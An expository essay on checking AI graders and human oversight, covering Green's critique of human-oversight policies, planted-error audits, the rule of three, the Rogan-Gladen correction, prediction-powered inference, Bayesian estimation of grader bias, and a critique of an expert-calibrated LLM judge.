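Many laws and policies require a human to oversee an algorithm whether or not any of these conditions hold. Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms look legitimate and help agencies and vendors avoid blame. He recommends that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review.

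His first claim is too strong if it means that human review never works. Green himself mentions Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The reviewers who could read the whole article also caught most of the errors they were shown. But these successes support his remedy, because they show that people can measure whether oversight works. A developer could publish the share of planted errors that its reviewers caught, just as it publishes how often an automated grader agrees with people.

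A formal checkpoint may require little of the person approving. The literature-review tool in *Usable Is Not Enough* required users to approve the AI's work at several stages, but a single confirmation was enough each time. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 22 of the 63 participants (35%) gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Those who expected it to save more time tended to trust it more. Some of this trust may have been justified. The researchers didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check or measure how accurate the summaries were, and the record of approvals would show neither.

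Better evidence comes from what reviewers do. Green treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign, but this and other signs can also have innocent causes:

| Sign of approval without checking | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reverse almost no grades | The grader is very accurate | Plant grades that are known to be wrong |
| They finish faster than anyone could read the answers | Most answers are short or repetitive | Compare their times with normal reading speed |
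| They agree with the grader much more when they can see its verdicts | Its reasons point to real faults | Ask other experts to settle a sample of the differences |
| They never open the transcript | The disputed passage is already on the screen | Plant errors that only the full transcript reveals |

Planted errors are the most useful test because they measure directly what share of errors reviewers catch, without relying on the reviewers' own accounts. If a developer hides 50 wrong grades among 1,000 and reviewers reverse ten of them, the reviewers have caught 20%. If experts who can't see a grader's verdicts normally disagree with 8% of them, reviewers who change only 0.2% are probably approving verdicts without checking them.

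### What a clean sample can rule out

Even when careful reviewers find no mistakes in a sample of grades, the grader may still make some. If a grader has an error rate of r, the chance that n randomly chosen grades contain no error is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 100 grades and a 3% error rate, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 3%. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

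Across 10,000 grades, 3% would mean 300 mistakes. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, reviewers would need a clean sample of about 3,000.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every mistake in the sample. If they catch only 41% of mistakes, like the people who relied on an AI explanation, the limit for 100 clean grades rises from 3% to about 7%.

### Correcting an automated count

The number of answers that a grader flags includes false alarms and omits the harm it missed. Once people have measured both kinds of error, arithmetic can correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. Flags come from both groups:

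flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It can change a result a great deal. Here two imaginary graders each flag 400 of 10,000 answers, or 4%:

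| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 205 | 306 |
| False alarms | 195 | 94 |
| Unsafe answers missed | 51 | 306 |
| True rate | 2.6% | 6.1% |

A reader who saw only "4% flagged" would overestimate the harm in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

When harm is rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity, because even a low rate of false alarms among the many safe answers produces many flags. If Grader A's specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, the estimated true rate of harm would rise from 2.6% to 3.8%. Raising its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 would only lower the estimate to 2.3%.

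Small samples can't measure specificity that closely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers applied the formula to a judge that decided whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968, but with so few pairs, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers rightly carried this uncertainty into their final estimates. They also acknowledged that they measured the error rates on pairs involving AI reviews and only assumed the same rates held for pairs of human reviews.

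The formula fails when the error rates change. If a new model's harmful answers are subtler than those in the sample, the grader's sensitivity will fall and the corrected figure will be too low. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sample doesn't need the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as the full test, so evaluators can add unsafe answers to the sample to measure sensitivity well.

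The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. A grader that flags answers at random provides no information for any statistical method to recover. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference lets an evaluator combine a few human labels with many automated ones. The human labels alone would give an unbiased but noisy estimate, and the automated labels alone would give a precise but possibly biased one. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates this tradeoff with 100 human labels and 5,000 automated ones. The method takes the automated rate for the full set and adjusts it by the average difference between human and automated labels in a random sample.

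Suppose a grader flags 4% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random 500 and find 17 unsafe (3.4%), while the grader flagged 24 of the same 500 (4.8%). The grader overstated the rate in this sample by 1.4 points, so the adjusted estimate for the full set is 4% − 1.4%, or 2.6%. The human labels alone would have given 3.4%. The adjusted estimate is lower because the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more unsafe answers than average.

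The basic method helps only if the grader is good enough. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much the automated labels count. With Grader A's error rates and 500 randomly chosen human labels, the approximate margins of error at 95% confidence would be:

| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
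|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 |
| Correction formula | ±1.8 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 |

The correction formula does worse than ignoring the grader because it has to estimate two error rates from the same 500 answers. Basic prediction-powered inference gains nothing here because Grader A disagrees with people almost as often as answers are unsafe. PPI++ is as precise as having people grade about 800 answers without the grader, so the grader saves around 300 human labels.

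Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough for the correction formula to beat the same number of human labels used alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. So even on statistical grounds alone, human labels are sometimes the better use of a grading budget.

The correction formula has a practical advantage over PPI++, though, which needs human labels for each new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that evaluators can reuse the formula's human-graded sample for other models, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. A developer that releases models every few weeks will be tempted to keep reusing an old sample, but should at least use a few new answers to check that the error rates haven't changed.

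### Estimating the grader's bias alongside the result

A single error rate doesn't show whether a grader is harsh towards every model, favours one model or struggles with one kind of question. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate these biases together with the result the evaluator is trying to measure. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the petunia test.

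In their main example, a researcher wants to know which of two models answers 50 questions better. The researcher and an automated grader both score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The method treats each score as a visible sign of an underlying quality φ:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the program and −1 for the person, and the model variable is +1 for one model and −1 for the other. The graders therefore differ by 2β₁ and the models by 2β₂. Cutpoints, also estimated from the data, convert φ into scores from 1 to 10. They are necessary because the step from 4 to 5 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10.

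If 2β₁ were −0.5, for instance, the program would be harsher than the person. On this scale, a shift of −0.5 multiplies the odds of reaching any given score by about 0.61. If the person gave half of the answers a 5 or more, the program would give 38% of them a 5 or more.

The approach is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each β and narrows it as data arrive, which gives a range for each bias instead of a single number. If the range for 2β₁ excludes zero, the graders differ systematically. If it lies entirely within a narrow band around zero that the evaluator chose beforehand, the graders are equivalent for practical purposes.

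Evaluators can add a term for each combination of grader and model to see whether an automated grader favours models from its own family, and a term for each combination of grader and question to see which questions graders disagree on. If several people and several programs do the grading, the method can distinguish one grader's strictness from a general difference between human and automated grading.

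It can also explain low agreement. In one example, the graders mostly ranked the answers alike but used different parts of the scale, which pushed Krippendorff's alpha below zero and made the rubric look hopeless. Alpha rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness from the predicted scores. An evaluator could fix this kind of disagreement by adjusting the scores, whereas random disagreement would require a clearer rubric or better graders.

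All the data are simulated, so the examples show how the method works, not how biased real graders are. The method also can't detect a bias that people and programs share, because a shared bias creates no difference between their grades.

### Judges calibrated to experts

Some evaluators hope to get expert authority for the price of an automated grader. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists about how they assess AI answers, turned the specialists' reasoning into written standards and refined an LLM judge until it reproduced expert labels. They first applied the judge to news, where it classifies each answer by the type of source it cites, whether the outlet is state-controlled and whether the answer is politically neutral.

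Two experts labeled about 150 held-out sources. Their agreement on source type had an alpha of 0.83, and the automated judge's average F1 against their settled labels was 0.81. For neutrality, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86. This is good evidence that a program can apply the experts' written standards to new cases.

The paper's most striking comparison is weaker. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 in detecting bad sources, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for judges that two AI coding agents built without expert help. But those agents received only a minimal description of the task and had to write their own rubrics. The experts counted commercial and informal sources as bad, and nothing the agents were given indicated that. A fairer test would give an ordinary LLM judge the finished standards. If it did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from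 writing the rules down, which any developer could do. The guided judge's ratings of an answer's overall sourcing quality also correlated only modestly with the experts' ratings, at 0.37.

All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, whose evaluation method the paper promotes. They argue that AI companies can't credibly grade themselves and that regulators seldom have the expertise, a gap their method is designed to fill. They may be right, but they have a commercial interest in readers believing it. The test topics include tasks specific to customers or products, and if Forum AI's customers include companies whose models it grades, it would have a conflict of interest of its own.

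The paper also calls for evaluation based on "identifiable human expertise" but doesn't name its experts. It describes its interviewees by role, such as former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and finance executives. Readers can't check these experts' records or ask them to defend a standard, so the evaluation loses much of the accountability that named experts would add.

Naming the experts would help only if they kept some control over the grading. An expert who approved a rubric in January has not approved the verdicts an automated judge gives in June, perhaps after the company behind it has updated the underlying model. To justify the use of their names, the experts could regularly grade a random sample of new answers, both passes and failures, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator would publish how often the experts and the judge disagreed, and the experts could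 withdraw their names if the judge's verdicts drifted too far from their own.
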